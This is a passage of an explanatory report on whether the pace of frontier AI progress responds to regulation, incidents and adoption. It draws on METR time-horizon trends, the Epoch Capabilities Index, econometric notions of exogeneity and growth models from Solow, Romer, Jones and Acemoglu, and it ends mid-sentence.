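# Does frontier AI progress respond to regulation, incidents and adoption?

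## What would it mean for AI progress to be independent of events?

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. The measured capabilities of these systems have risen so smoothly since about 2019 that many forecasts just extend the trend line. These forecasts treat the pace of progress as exogenous, which in economics means determined by forces outside the system under study, so that events inside the system don't affect it. The pace is endogenous if policy, demand, accidents or earlier progress can change it.

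Whether AI progress responds to events matters to people making decisions about it. A regulator considering licences for large training runs needs to know whether the rule would slow the frontier, delay it by a few months, or only change who gets there first. An investor needs to know whether another ten billion dollars would bring a capability forward or whether a rival would have reached it on the same date anyway. A forecaster who publishes a number for 2030 needs to know whether it will still hold once the regulator and the investor have acted. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which early action can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for firm data can leave society exposed. They consider a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration all plausible before 2030. The severity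 of the dilemma depends partly on whether government action can change the pace of progress at all.

### What goes into a frontier model

Laboratories turn a handful of inputs into capability, meaning what tests show an AI system can do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gathers the available estimates of how fast each input grows.

| Input | What it is | Estimated growth per year |
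|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Computation that trains a model people then use | 4 to 5 times, since 2010 |
| Experimental compute | Computation that researchers use to test ideas | About 3.3 times (the figure for all AI chips) |
| Inference compute | Computation that runs trained models, for customers or inside the laboratory | No public figures for research use |
| Researchers | People who design, test and train models | 2 to 3 times (all staff at frontier laboratories, 2023–2025) |
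| Data | Text, code and practice problems that models learn from | Almost no estimates |
| Algorithmic efficiency | How little training compute a fixed level of capability requires | 3 times for the first stage of training, 3.5 to 10 times for all stages together |

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute on final training runs, where outsiders tend to look, and the other 90% on experiments. A rule that counted only final runs would have missed most of that compute. Running finished models has also become part of research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

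Algorithmic efficiency is the least tangible item in the table. If it triples in a year, a laboratory can match last year's performance with a third of the compute. The compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a basic text-prediction test fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Economists usually assume that algorithmic efficiency and training compute multiply, so four times the compute and three times the efficiency have the same effect as twelve times the compute. Under that assumption, a laboratory that loses chips can make up the loss with better algorithms.

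### Two measures of capability

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, publishes the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR timed professionals on most of a set of more than a hundred software tasks. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and for GPT-5 it is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This is a measure of task difficulty, not of how long GPT-5 can work unattended. GPT-5 is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it finishes.

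*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. But the measure is coarse. METR (2026) put the usual error at a factor of about two in either direction and reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. Since May 2026, METR has also warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

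The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, merges 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. It borrows its method from school examinations, where two pupils may sit different papers. Each model has a capability $C$, and each benchmark has a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$ that sets how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha (C-D)}}$$

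A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities from test scores alone and assumes nothing about release dates, compute or developers, so the method has no built-in trend that could hide a real change in the pace of progress. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index came out, Epoch AI found that a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, proposed using it to detect sudden accelerations. The index can mislead when developers have tuned a model to the benchmarks.

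### Three claims that sound alike

The claim that AI progress is independent of events can mean any of three things. The first is that past events did not visibly move the trend. This could be true because events do not matter, but also because the events were small, their effects have not arrived yet, their effects cancelled out, or the measure is too coarse to show them.

The forecasting claim is that an analyst can predict the trend in AI progress without modelling events. This can be true even if events strongly affect progress. For example, investors put large sums into AI throughout the years used to fit the trend, so the slope already includes the effect of that investment, and the forecast will do well as long as investment continues at a similar rate.

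The claim about intervention is that the trend would continue even if somebody deliberately acted to change it. Neither of the other two claims implies it, and it is the one the regulator needs.

Econometrics has a vocabulary for these differences. It comes from *Exogeneity*, a 1979 working paper by Engle, Hendry and Richard that became a journal article in 1983. They called a variable exogenous for a given purpose if an analyst can take its values as given and lose no relevant information. One example covers all three grades. Cunningham and colleagues compared models' index scores with the logarithm of their training compute and found a slope of about 6.5. On that slope, half the compute goes with about 4.5 fewer points, or a little less than one doubling of the time horizon. A regulator might want to use this slope to predict what a cap on compute would do.

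Weak exogeneity holds if the analyst can estimate the slope without studying how laboratories chose their compute. It fails if, for example, laboratories gave the most compute to designs that already looked best, because some of the apparent benefit of compute then comes from the designs.

Strong exogeneity also requires that past capability has no influence on later compute. A forecaster could then project compute first and use the slope to predict capability from it. This is hard to believe for AI, since better models bring in revenue that firms spend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues regard that effect as self-evident for a single firm.

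Super exogeneity is weak exogeneity together with a different condition: the slope must stay the same when somebody changes how laboratories set their compute. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2010), in *Exogeneity Revisited*, objected that the 1983 definition is ambiguous, and showed that under a common textbook version of it the verdict can depend on how the analyst chooses to write down the parameters. He proposed a plainer test:

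$$P(y \mid do(x)) = P(y \mid x)$$

The left side describes what follows when someone sets $x$ to a value, and the right side describes what observers see when $x$ happens to take that value. For the regulator, the test is whether a laboratory limited by law to a given amount of compute does as well as one that freely chose the same amount.

The past relationship between compute and AI progress may not hold under a compute cap. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic improvements have so far paid off mainly in very large training runs. One possible explanation they give is that researchers looked for such improvements because compute was growing. If so, a cap would give researchers a reason to look for algorithms that do well with little compute, and the past relationship would overstate how much the cap slows progress. If large runs are instead technically necessary, better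 algorithms will do much less to make up for missing chips. It is hard to tell which explanation is right from past data, which come from laboratories without a cap.

The economist Robert Lucas made the general argument, now known as the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Governments then compared policies using large statistical models of how firms and households had behaved in the past. Lucas pointed out that firms and households choose their behaviour partly in response to policy, so a new policy changes the relationships inside the model. One of his examples is a tax credit for buying machinery. The standard method treated every such credit as permanent, but a firm that expects the credit to lapse next year has an extra reason to buy now. With a 14% cost of capital and 15% annual depreciation, a credit that comes often and never lasts would raise the capital stock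 firms want by about seven times as much as the standard method predicted. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, the increase would be about 4.5 times the prediction.

Lucas granted that these models forecast the next few quarters well, but he denied that this was evidence of their value for judging policy. Much the same applies to an analyst who has extended METR's curve correctly for several years. *Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis* (Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon, 1998) accordingly discusses the kinds of exogeneity among the conditions for reliable policy analysis. The critique does not establish whether a forecast will be too high or too low, and in Lucas's example about household spending the standard prediction can miss in either direction. For AI, the critique is a reason to distrust an extrapolation under a new rule, but not a reason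 to expect the rule to work.

### A delay is not a slowdown

If an event affects AI progress, it may cause a one-off delay, after which growth resumes at the old rate, or a lasting slowdown, in which the growth rate falls and the gap from the original trend widens every year. The table sets today's time horizon to 1 and compares the seven-month doubling with a seven-month halt and with a doubling time that rises to fourteen months.

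| Months from now | Old trend | Seven-month halt, then old rate | Doubling every fourteen months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 28 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 56 | 256 | 128 | 16 |

After fourteen months, the halt and the slower growth have both put the frontier seven months behind, so anyone who measures the delay that early cannot tell which one occurred. After 56 months, the frontier is still seven months behind if there was a halt, but 28 months behind if growth slowed. A halt may even delay progress by less than its own length if researchers keep working on ideas during it and apply them all when training restarts.

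Mild slowdowns are hard to detect early. If the doubling time lengthens from seven months to eight, the time horizon after 56 months is 128 times its starting value, the same as after a complete seven-month halt. Yet after the first year the slower curve is 14% below the old one, well within the factor-of-two error that METR gives for a single model. Fitting a line through many models would reveal the change sooner, but probably not within a year.

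### Pace, release and direction

An AI capability can exist before the public gets a model that has it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes work in which METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If a regulator delays a release by three months, the delay at first changes only what customers can buy. It can affect frontier progress later, because a model earns nothing until it is on sale. Cunningham and colleagues expect that, if progress still depends on scale, even minor obstacles to deployment will slow revenue and therefore further growth in compute.

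Events can also redirect research without slowing it. For example, after a serious accident with coding agents, laboratories might move a third of their researchers from software to medicine. METR's time horizon, which is based mainly on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, might well then grow more slowly while progress elsewhere sped up. Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity would help reveal such a shift, but there is no index for medicine. A single curve is therefore weak evidence about the frontier as a whole, whether it bends or stays straight.

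### From event to capability

No law or accident acts on capability directly. It has to work through a chain:

event → money, compute, talent or permission → research inputs → capability

A safety incident might frighten investors (money), an export control might cut off chips (compute), a visa rule might keep researchers out (talent), and a court might forbid a training run (permission). Each event affects progress only as far as it changes the inputs that laboratories use. Economists measure the strength of a causal link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another. The elasticity of a chain of links is the product of their elasticities.

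If a scandal cut a laboratory's revenue by 20%, and spending on compute had an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to revenue (a value chosen only for illustration), compute would fall by about 10%. With the slope of 6.5, that is a loss of roughly 0.7 index points, or about one month of progress at the seven-month doubling rate. If investors covered the shortfall, the elasticity would be close to zero and the lost revenue would have little or no effect on the frontier. This is plausible because laboratories still pay for most of their spending with outside investment. The slope used to convert compute into index points also comes from laboratories that chose their own compute, so the doubt about super exogeneity applies here too.

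In a feedback loop, progress changes something, such as revenue, politics or research tools, that then changes later progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the recent pace of progress at Anthropic was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the estimate is hard for outsiders to check. If the assessment is right, the pace is already endogenous in one respect, and an event that delays progress by a month also delays better research tools by a month.

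## Do steady capability trends show that events do not matter?

The steady trend is the best evidence that frontier AI progress is independent of outside events. Since 2019, funding for AI laboratories has grown from modest to enormous, with a sharp jump after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero to above 5% in 2022 and 2023. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China from October 2022, and the European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. The time horizon kept doubling throughout. When Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon for the leading models, release date alone accounted for 98% of the variation, so someone could have forecast the frontier well without knowing about any of these events.

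The trend is also not a product of how METR calculates it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks with more flexible statistical methods. They do not dispute the exponential growth, and they note that it is a finding rather than an assumption because the estimates do not use release dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for METR's uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could still change if METR happened to time stronger professionals on the harder tasks, a possible bias that has not been tested.

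### The line has become steeper

The doubling time is now shorter than seven months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, a LessWrong post by ryan_greenblatt (2025), put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on press coverage of the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, gives the update's figure as roughly 3.6 months. By then, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, though that length is rough because most of the human times in METR's new set of tasks are estimates.

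| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Historical rate, as of August 2025 | about 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | about 135 days | 6.5 times |
| November 2026 update | about 110 days | 10 times |

If progress depended only on time, it would have no obvious reason to speed up. But someone who thinks progress is independent of outside events can reply that the speedup does not line up with any law or interest-rate decision. It began around September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, which started the practice of training models to reason at length before they answer. The later part of the speedup coincides with AI's growing help in AI research.

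Underlying progress can also slow while the trend line stays straight. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 (March 2023) had a horizon of 4 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) had one of more than two hours, so the frontier crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between those dates. If the estimate is right, a straight trend line through that range means that underlying ability was improving more slowly then than before or after.

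The trend line is also based on tasks whose answers a program can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons that forecasters derive from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI's performance on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months at one company is a short record, but it is a reason not to treat one smooth series as a measure of the pace of AI progress in general.

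### Has the curve begun to flatten?

If growth were already levelling off, there would be less steady growth to explain. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (February 2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first, then straight, then flat, to METR's 15 leading models up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which each month's gain is smaller than the last, was 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

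Much of that difference comes from how each side measures error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% miss counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues minimised the error in the horizon itself, which lets a handful of recent models dominate the fit. They concede that the comparison is not fair. Another reason METR rejects sigmoid fits is that the left side of a sigmoid looks just like an exponential, so without clear signs of slowing, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

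Ge and colleagues also proposed a mechanism. They treated the horizon $h$ as the product of two technologies, each a function of the release date $d$:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl[1+\gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr]$$

Here $b$ is the base model's ability and $r is the reasoning ability that developers add through further training. Each follows its own sigmoid. They estimate that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning will pass its own in June 2026. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens. If they are right, the exponential trend comes from a succession of separate technologies, and it will end unless somebody finds another that improves ability as much as reasoning did.

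The data since then fit the simple sigmoid poorly. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection point with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so a curve that passes close to GPT-5 must level off below about four and a half hours. Two weeks after Ge and colleagues posted their paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, at roughly 12 hours. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer written when 12 hours was the record, warns that measurements near that length are especially noisy because METR had few tasks that long. Even so, a horizon of a working week is almost nine times the sigmoid's ceiling, a gap far too large for the known errors to explain.

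The two-technology model has done little better, since growth was faster in November 2026 than when Ge and colleagues wrote. They also proved that multiplying a fixed number of evenly spaced sigmoids gives growth whose percentage rate declines from one wave to the next, but the actual rate has risen. The general point still holds, though. An exponential may consist of separate advances, each of which somebody had to look for and pay for, and the smoothness of the total does not show that the next advance would arrive on schedule if the money stopped.

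### Compute grew steadily too

OpenAI's compute also grew at a steady rate after 2019. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared the time horizons of OpenAI's models with the compute that OpenAI used for training and experiments from 2018 to 2025. They estimated the compute from OpenAI's tax filings and data from Epoch AI, with some guesswork about chips and prices. On a logarithmic scale, both series were roughly straight lines with nearly the same slope.

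This is a serious problem for the case for independence. Suppose that the horizon $Y$ depends only on the date $t$, or alternatively that it depends only on research compute $R$:

$$\log Y = a + bt \qquad \text{or} \qquad \log Y = a' + c\log R$$

If compute has grown at a steady rate $r$, then $\log R = r_0 + rt$, and the compute equation becomes

$$\log Y = (a' + c\,r_0) + (c\,r)\,t$$

This is also a straight line in time, and if $b = cr$ the two equations fit the past equally well, so more years of the same data would not distinguish them. If only the date matters, a cap on compute would not affect growth in the horizon, but if only compute matters, that growth would fall in proportion to the fall in compute growth.

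Whitfill and colleagues derive the compute equation from assumptions about how laboratories make progress. They start with effective compute, the product of training compute $C$ and algorithmic efficiency $A$, and let the horizon be some function of it, $Y = F(AC)$. Writing $g$ for a growth rate, this gives

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

where $\gamma$ is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute. Algorithmic efficiency needs its own explanation, and for that they use a standard economic model of ideas in which researchers find improvements by running experiments with compute $E$:

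$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda} \qquad\text{so that}\qquad g_A \propto \frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

More experimental compute speeds up the search. The $A^{\beta}$ in the denominator means that improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. With a constant amount of experimental compute, algorithms would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. With steadily growing experimental compute, $g_A$ settles at the rate where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which requires $\lambda g_E = \beta g_A$. Hence

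$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

At recent growth rates, half of the adjustment to this rate takes only a matter of months. The last assumption is that training and experiments keep fixed shares of total research compute $R$, so that both grow at the rate $g_R$. Then

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_R$$

The horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so in this model $\gamma$ must also have been constant. If $\gamma$ stays constant, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would then cause a lasting slowdown rather than a one-off delay, with the horizon's doubling time rising from seven months to fourteen.

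### Models released on the same day

Separating the effect of compute from the effect of time requires models that differ in compute but not in release date. Whitfill and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Meta released Llama 3.1 in three sizes at once, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and essentially the same algorithms, so release date cannot explain why the largest is better than the smallest.

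Whitfill and colleagues inferred time horizons from benchmark scores for most of the models. For Llama, they also measured the horizon on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. They then fitted 30 data points with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark but one slope for all of them. The shared slope had an $R^2$ of 0.906, meaning it accounted for about 91% of the variation left after the starting levels. Gains tapered off somewhat among the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama on the same amount of text, so the balance between model size and training data varied. Correcting for this raised the $R^2$ to 0.949.

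The estimated elasticity is about 0.45, so doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by roughly 37%. This is the effect of compute alone, because the algorithms within each family were essentially the same.

The test uses only two model families, neither of which was at the frontier by 2026, and Whitfill and colleagues do not call the evidence decisive. A curve that allows the elasticity to decline with scale fits slightly better than a straight line. The most important limit is that the test covers only the link from training compute to capability. The link from experimental compute to better algorithms comes from the economic model, and comparing models within a family cannot test it because they share the same algorithms.

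Frontier progress would still depend on compute even if the untested link did not hold and algorithms improved on a fixed schedule. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year, and training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year. At those rates, halving the growth rate of training compute would cut the growth rate of the horizon by about 27%, compared with 50% under full proportionality. The estimate for algorithms is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year. Across that interval, the cut ranges from roughly 35% down to 15%.

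### From growth rates to dates

Whitfill and colleagues applied their rule to OpenAI's spending forecast, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. In that forecast, compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. Models would then complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implied. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows. If returns to compute also diminish with scale, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

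Progress has been faster than forecast. At a seven-month doubling time, starting from GPT-5, frontier models would have reached tasks of about ten hours in November 2026 and a forty-hour week around the start of 2028. GPT-6 Astra had already reached about a week by November 2026. Two more doublings, at 3.6 months each, would bring one-month tasks in the middle of 2027, though this extrapolation has the same weaknesses as the earlier one. The forecast's main premise was the slower compute growth in OpenAI's plan, which was not due until around 2028, so the forecast missed before that slowdown could have any effect.

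The miss is evidence against the simple rule. In the OpenAI data, compute and the time horizon grew at about the same rate, so if the horizon grows tenfold a year, research compute should too. But the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. A single company's compute can grow faster than the world total for a while, and the compute series leaves out the computation that laboratories now use to run AI models for research. Still, compute for training and experiments seems unlikely to explain the whole acceleration.

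### Research labour and scale

Labour is the most likely missing input. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute, which rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems that do research speed up progress without any growth in compute. They acknowledged this and tested what would happen if human researchers also mattered. With OpenAI's staff growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45%, close to the original 50%.

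That check assumed human staff. If AI systems made the effective research workforce grow as fast as compute, the same formula would give a cut of only about a third. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's assessment of Anthropic as evidence that extra research labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without hitting a compute bottleneck. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest claims about such bottlenecks, but that one could still appear later. So the strict rule of proportionality probably overstates what a compute slowdown alone would do today. But this is only weak support for the claim that progress is independent of events, because AI systems that do research need chips, which must be bought, and improve only as the models do. A compute slowdown would eventually slow the growth of the research workforce too, making the cut larger than a third.

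A separate line of research suggests that compute matters more than the usual accounts of algorithmic progress imply. Earlier work estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where that gain came from. They replaced the components of a small modern model one at a time with older versions and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Together, the changes accounted for less than a factor of ten. Improvements they could not test added less than another factor of ten, according to published estimates.

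Most of the missing gain appeared only at larger scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM after 2017. In experiments with models of up to 29 million parameters, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one, so the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. Extrapolating to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

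Research on algorithmic progress has also confused time with compute. Researchers measured this progress per year, but the compute budgets of notable models were growing about 4.1-fold a year, so much of what looked like new ideas may have been a few old ones that helped more as compute grew. If so, a freeze in training compute would also have stopped much of the measured progress in algorithms. However, the evidence comes from very small models and a long extrapolation, and it concerns only the first stage of training. We can therefore infer little from it about the reasoning techniques behind the gains since 2024, which matter most for the current trend.

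### The thermostat problem

A responsive system can also look steady because the influences on it cancel out. In a house with a good thermostat, the furnace burns more fuel on cold days and the indoor temperature stays at 20 degrees. Someone comparing fuel use with indoor temperature would find no relationship and might wrongly conclude that the furnace does not heat the house. Economists call this the thermostat problem, after an analogy Milton Friedman used for central banks.

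In symbols, suppose that a shock $x$ lowers the growth rate of capability and a response $u$ raises it:

$$g = g_0 - ax + bu$$

If companies and investors respond just enough to offset the shock, so that $u = (a/b)\,x$, then $g$ stays at $g_0$. The data will show no correlation between the shock and progress, however large $a$ is.

Some offsets are accidental. Rising interest rates made capital more expensive for technology companies in 2022, but late that year the success of ChatGPT made investors much more interested in AI. A steady trend through that period does not show that the cost of capital is irrelevant. Others are deliberate, as when a laboratory short of chips moves researchers to efficiency work.

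Competition may do the most to offset the effects of individual events. The frontier is the best model from any company, so if one company loses three months to a lawsuit or an accident, a rival's next release can fill the gap. The frontier's trend then barely changes, even though the event had a large effect on the company it hit. The 15 leading models that Ge and colleagues took from METR's data came from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the company with the newest one changed repeatedly from June 2024.

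A steady capability trend could mean that events don't affect progress or that laboratories compensate for them, and the distinction matters to regulators. A minor rule, or one that affects a single company, may well have little effect on the frontier because other companies make up the difference. But their ability to compensate is limited. If a rule capped compute for every laboratory at once, no rival could fill the gap, so past steadiness under small shocks would be a poor guide to its effect. Researchers can test for compensation by checking whether laboratories spent more, moved staff or delayed other work when something went wrong. Those changes would be visible even if the capability trend never moved.

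### Shocks too brief or too recent

From February 2019 to March 2023, METR's frontier series contains only four models: GPT-2, davinci-002, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and GPT-4. It has none between davinci-002, in May 2020, and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, in March 2022, so if every laboratory had stopped work for six months in 2021 and then caught up, the series would not show the pause. The trend's steadiness through the early events on the list is therefore weaker evidence than an $R^2$ of 0.98 suggests.

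More frequent releases have since added data points to the record, but METR's measurement error could still hide a short interruption. At a seven-month doubling time, a two-month halt at every laboratory would leave the horizon only about 18% below trend.

Some of the shocks also missed the frontier companies. All 15 models in the series came from American companies, whereas the chip controls were aimed at China. The trend line is therefore evidence that those companies kept advancing while a rival country faced restrictions, not that a frontier laboratory would keep advancing without chips.

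The effects of recent events are also hard to detect because capability responds late. A laboratory has to raise money, obtain chips, run experiments and train a model before METR can test anything, and Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out these delays. A law that took effect in the summer of 2026 could have changed investment plans within weeks but had almost no influence on the models METR reported on that November.

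## What do economic models say drives innovation, and what do they imply for AI?

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, through two world wars, the Great Depression and large changes in taxes, schooling and research funding. Economists argued for decades about what this steadiness meant, and researchers who face the same puzzle in AI progress have borrowed several of the resulting models.

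### Technology as a given

Robert Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956) explained output by capital, labour and technology. If the number of workers stays the same, each extra machine adds less than the one before, so investment can raise output per worker only so far. After that, growth comes from improvements in technology alone, and Solow took the rate of improvement as given. His *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957) measured technology's contribution as the growth left over after accounting for capital and labour. This residual was about seven-eighths of the growth in US output per hour of work between 1909 and 1949.

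A forecaster who extrapolates a capability curve over time treats AI progress much as Solow treated technology. Algorithmic efficiency is usually a residual too, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, because researchers estimate it from the capability gains that compute does not explain. A residual is evidence that something improved, but it doesn't show who paid for the improvement or what would have made them stop.

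Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) models why firms pay for research. An idea costs a lot to find and almost nothing to reuse, since any number of factories can work from the same design. Firms therefore do research only if patents or secrecy let them temporarily charge more than the cost of production. Research then responds to expected profit, and so to interest rates, patent law and the size of the market. Romer also assumed that each researcher finds new ideas in proportion to the existing stock of ideas. This makes the growth rate proportional to the number of researchers, so a subsidy that doubled research staff would permanently double the growth rate.

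### Ideas get harder to find

History contradicts that last prediction. Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, noted that the number of scientists and engineers in American research had risen about fivefold since 1950 and that growth had not sped up. He proposed a more general equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

The left side is the rate at which new ideas arrive. $A$ is the stock of ideas, which for AI means algorithmic efficiency, $L$ is research effort, and $\delta$ is a constant for overall research productivity. The exponent $\lambda$ allows for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles what they find at $\lambda = 1$ but adds only 41% at $\lambda = 0.5$. The exponent $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Romer's model has $\beta = 0$. At $\beta = 1$, a team of fixed size adds the same absolute amount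 every year, so the percentage growth rate falls as the stock grows.

Whitfill and colleagues used this equation with experimental compute in place of $L$. Growth again settles at the growth rate of research effort multiplied by $\lambda/\beta$, which Cunningham and colleagues call the return to research. A subsidy that raises the number of researchers once makes technology grow faster for a time. Growth then returns to its old rate, with technology at a permanently higher level. Lasting growth needs a research workforce that keeps growing, which for a whole economy ultimately depends on population. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) reaches the same result in a Solow-type model with a research sector, where saving and research intensity mainly determine long-run levels. It also describes conditions under which growth never settles, because a large stock of knowledge makes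 new ideas so scarce that innovation collapses and later rebounds.

Suppose, for example, that the return to AI research is 1 and algorithmic efficiency triples every year. A visa rule then permanently removes 10% of research effort, and the remaining effort grows as fast as before. Efficiency ends up about 10% below its old path, a delay of five weeks that never gets longer. If a rule instead halved the growth rate of research effort, the growth rate of efficiency would eventually halve too.

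The second case matters more for AI. Jones concluded that policy affects the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, because governments can do little about population growth. Frontier laboratories' staff and the world's stock of AI chips have grown two- to fourfold a year because spending on them kept rising, and a cap or a loss of investment could slow that growth directly. Jones's conclusion would apply to AI only once the laboratories are so large that the size of the wider economy limits their growth.

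Steady progress can also hide rapid growth in research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) studied the number of transistors on a computer chip, which had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. By the 2010s, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. Chip density had grown by about 35% a year and research effort by about 7%, so the return to research, the ratio of the two growth rates, was about 5.

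With a lower return, progress depends more on the growth of effort. The available figures for AI suggest a return of about 1. If $\lambda$ is also 1 and research effort stopped growing today, algorithmic efficiency would be 2.1 times its present level after one year and 3.2 times after two. If the old trend continued, it would be 3 times its present level after one year and 9 times after two. For chips, stopping the growth of research effort would have halved the growth rate of density only after density had risen 32-fold. These estimates exclude any help from AI itself.

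### Prices and markets steer research

The Jones equation has one kind of technology, so an event can make progress faster or slower but cannot redirect it. In *Directed Technical Change* (2002), Daron Acemoglu modeled firms that choose which technology to improve. High prices make it profitable to invent things that save or replace scarce inputs, while large markets make it profitable to invent things that work with plentiful inputs, because more people will buy them. When one input cannot easily replace the other, the price incentive is stronger, and firms direct research toward making better use of the scarce input.

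A laboratory that cannot buy more chips would therefore put more work into algorithms that save compute, provided that researchers and software cannot simply take the place of chips. How far this would help depends on whether such algorithms exist. Cunningham and colleagues write down a pessimistic extreme, in which algorithmic progress is useful only as long as there is enough training compute $T$ to exploit it:

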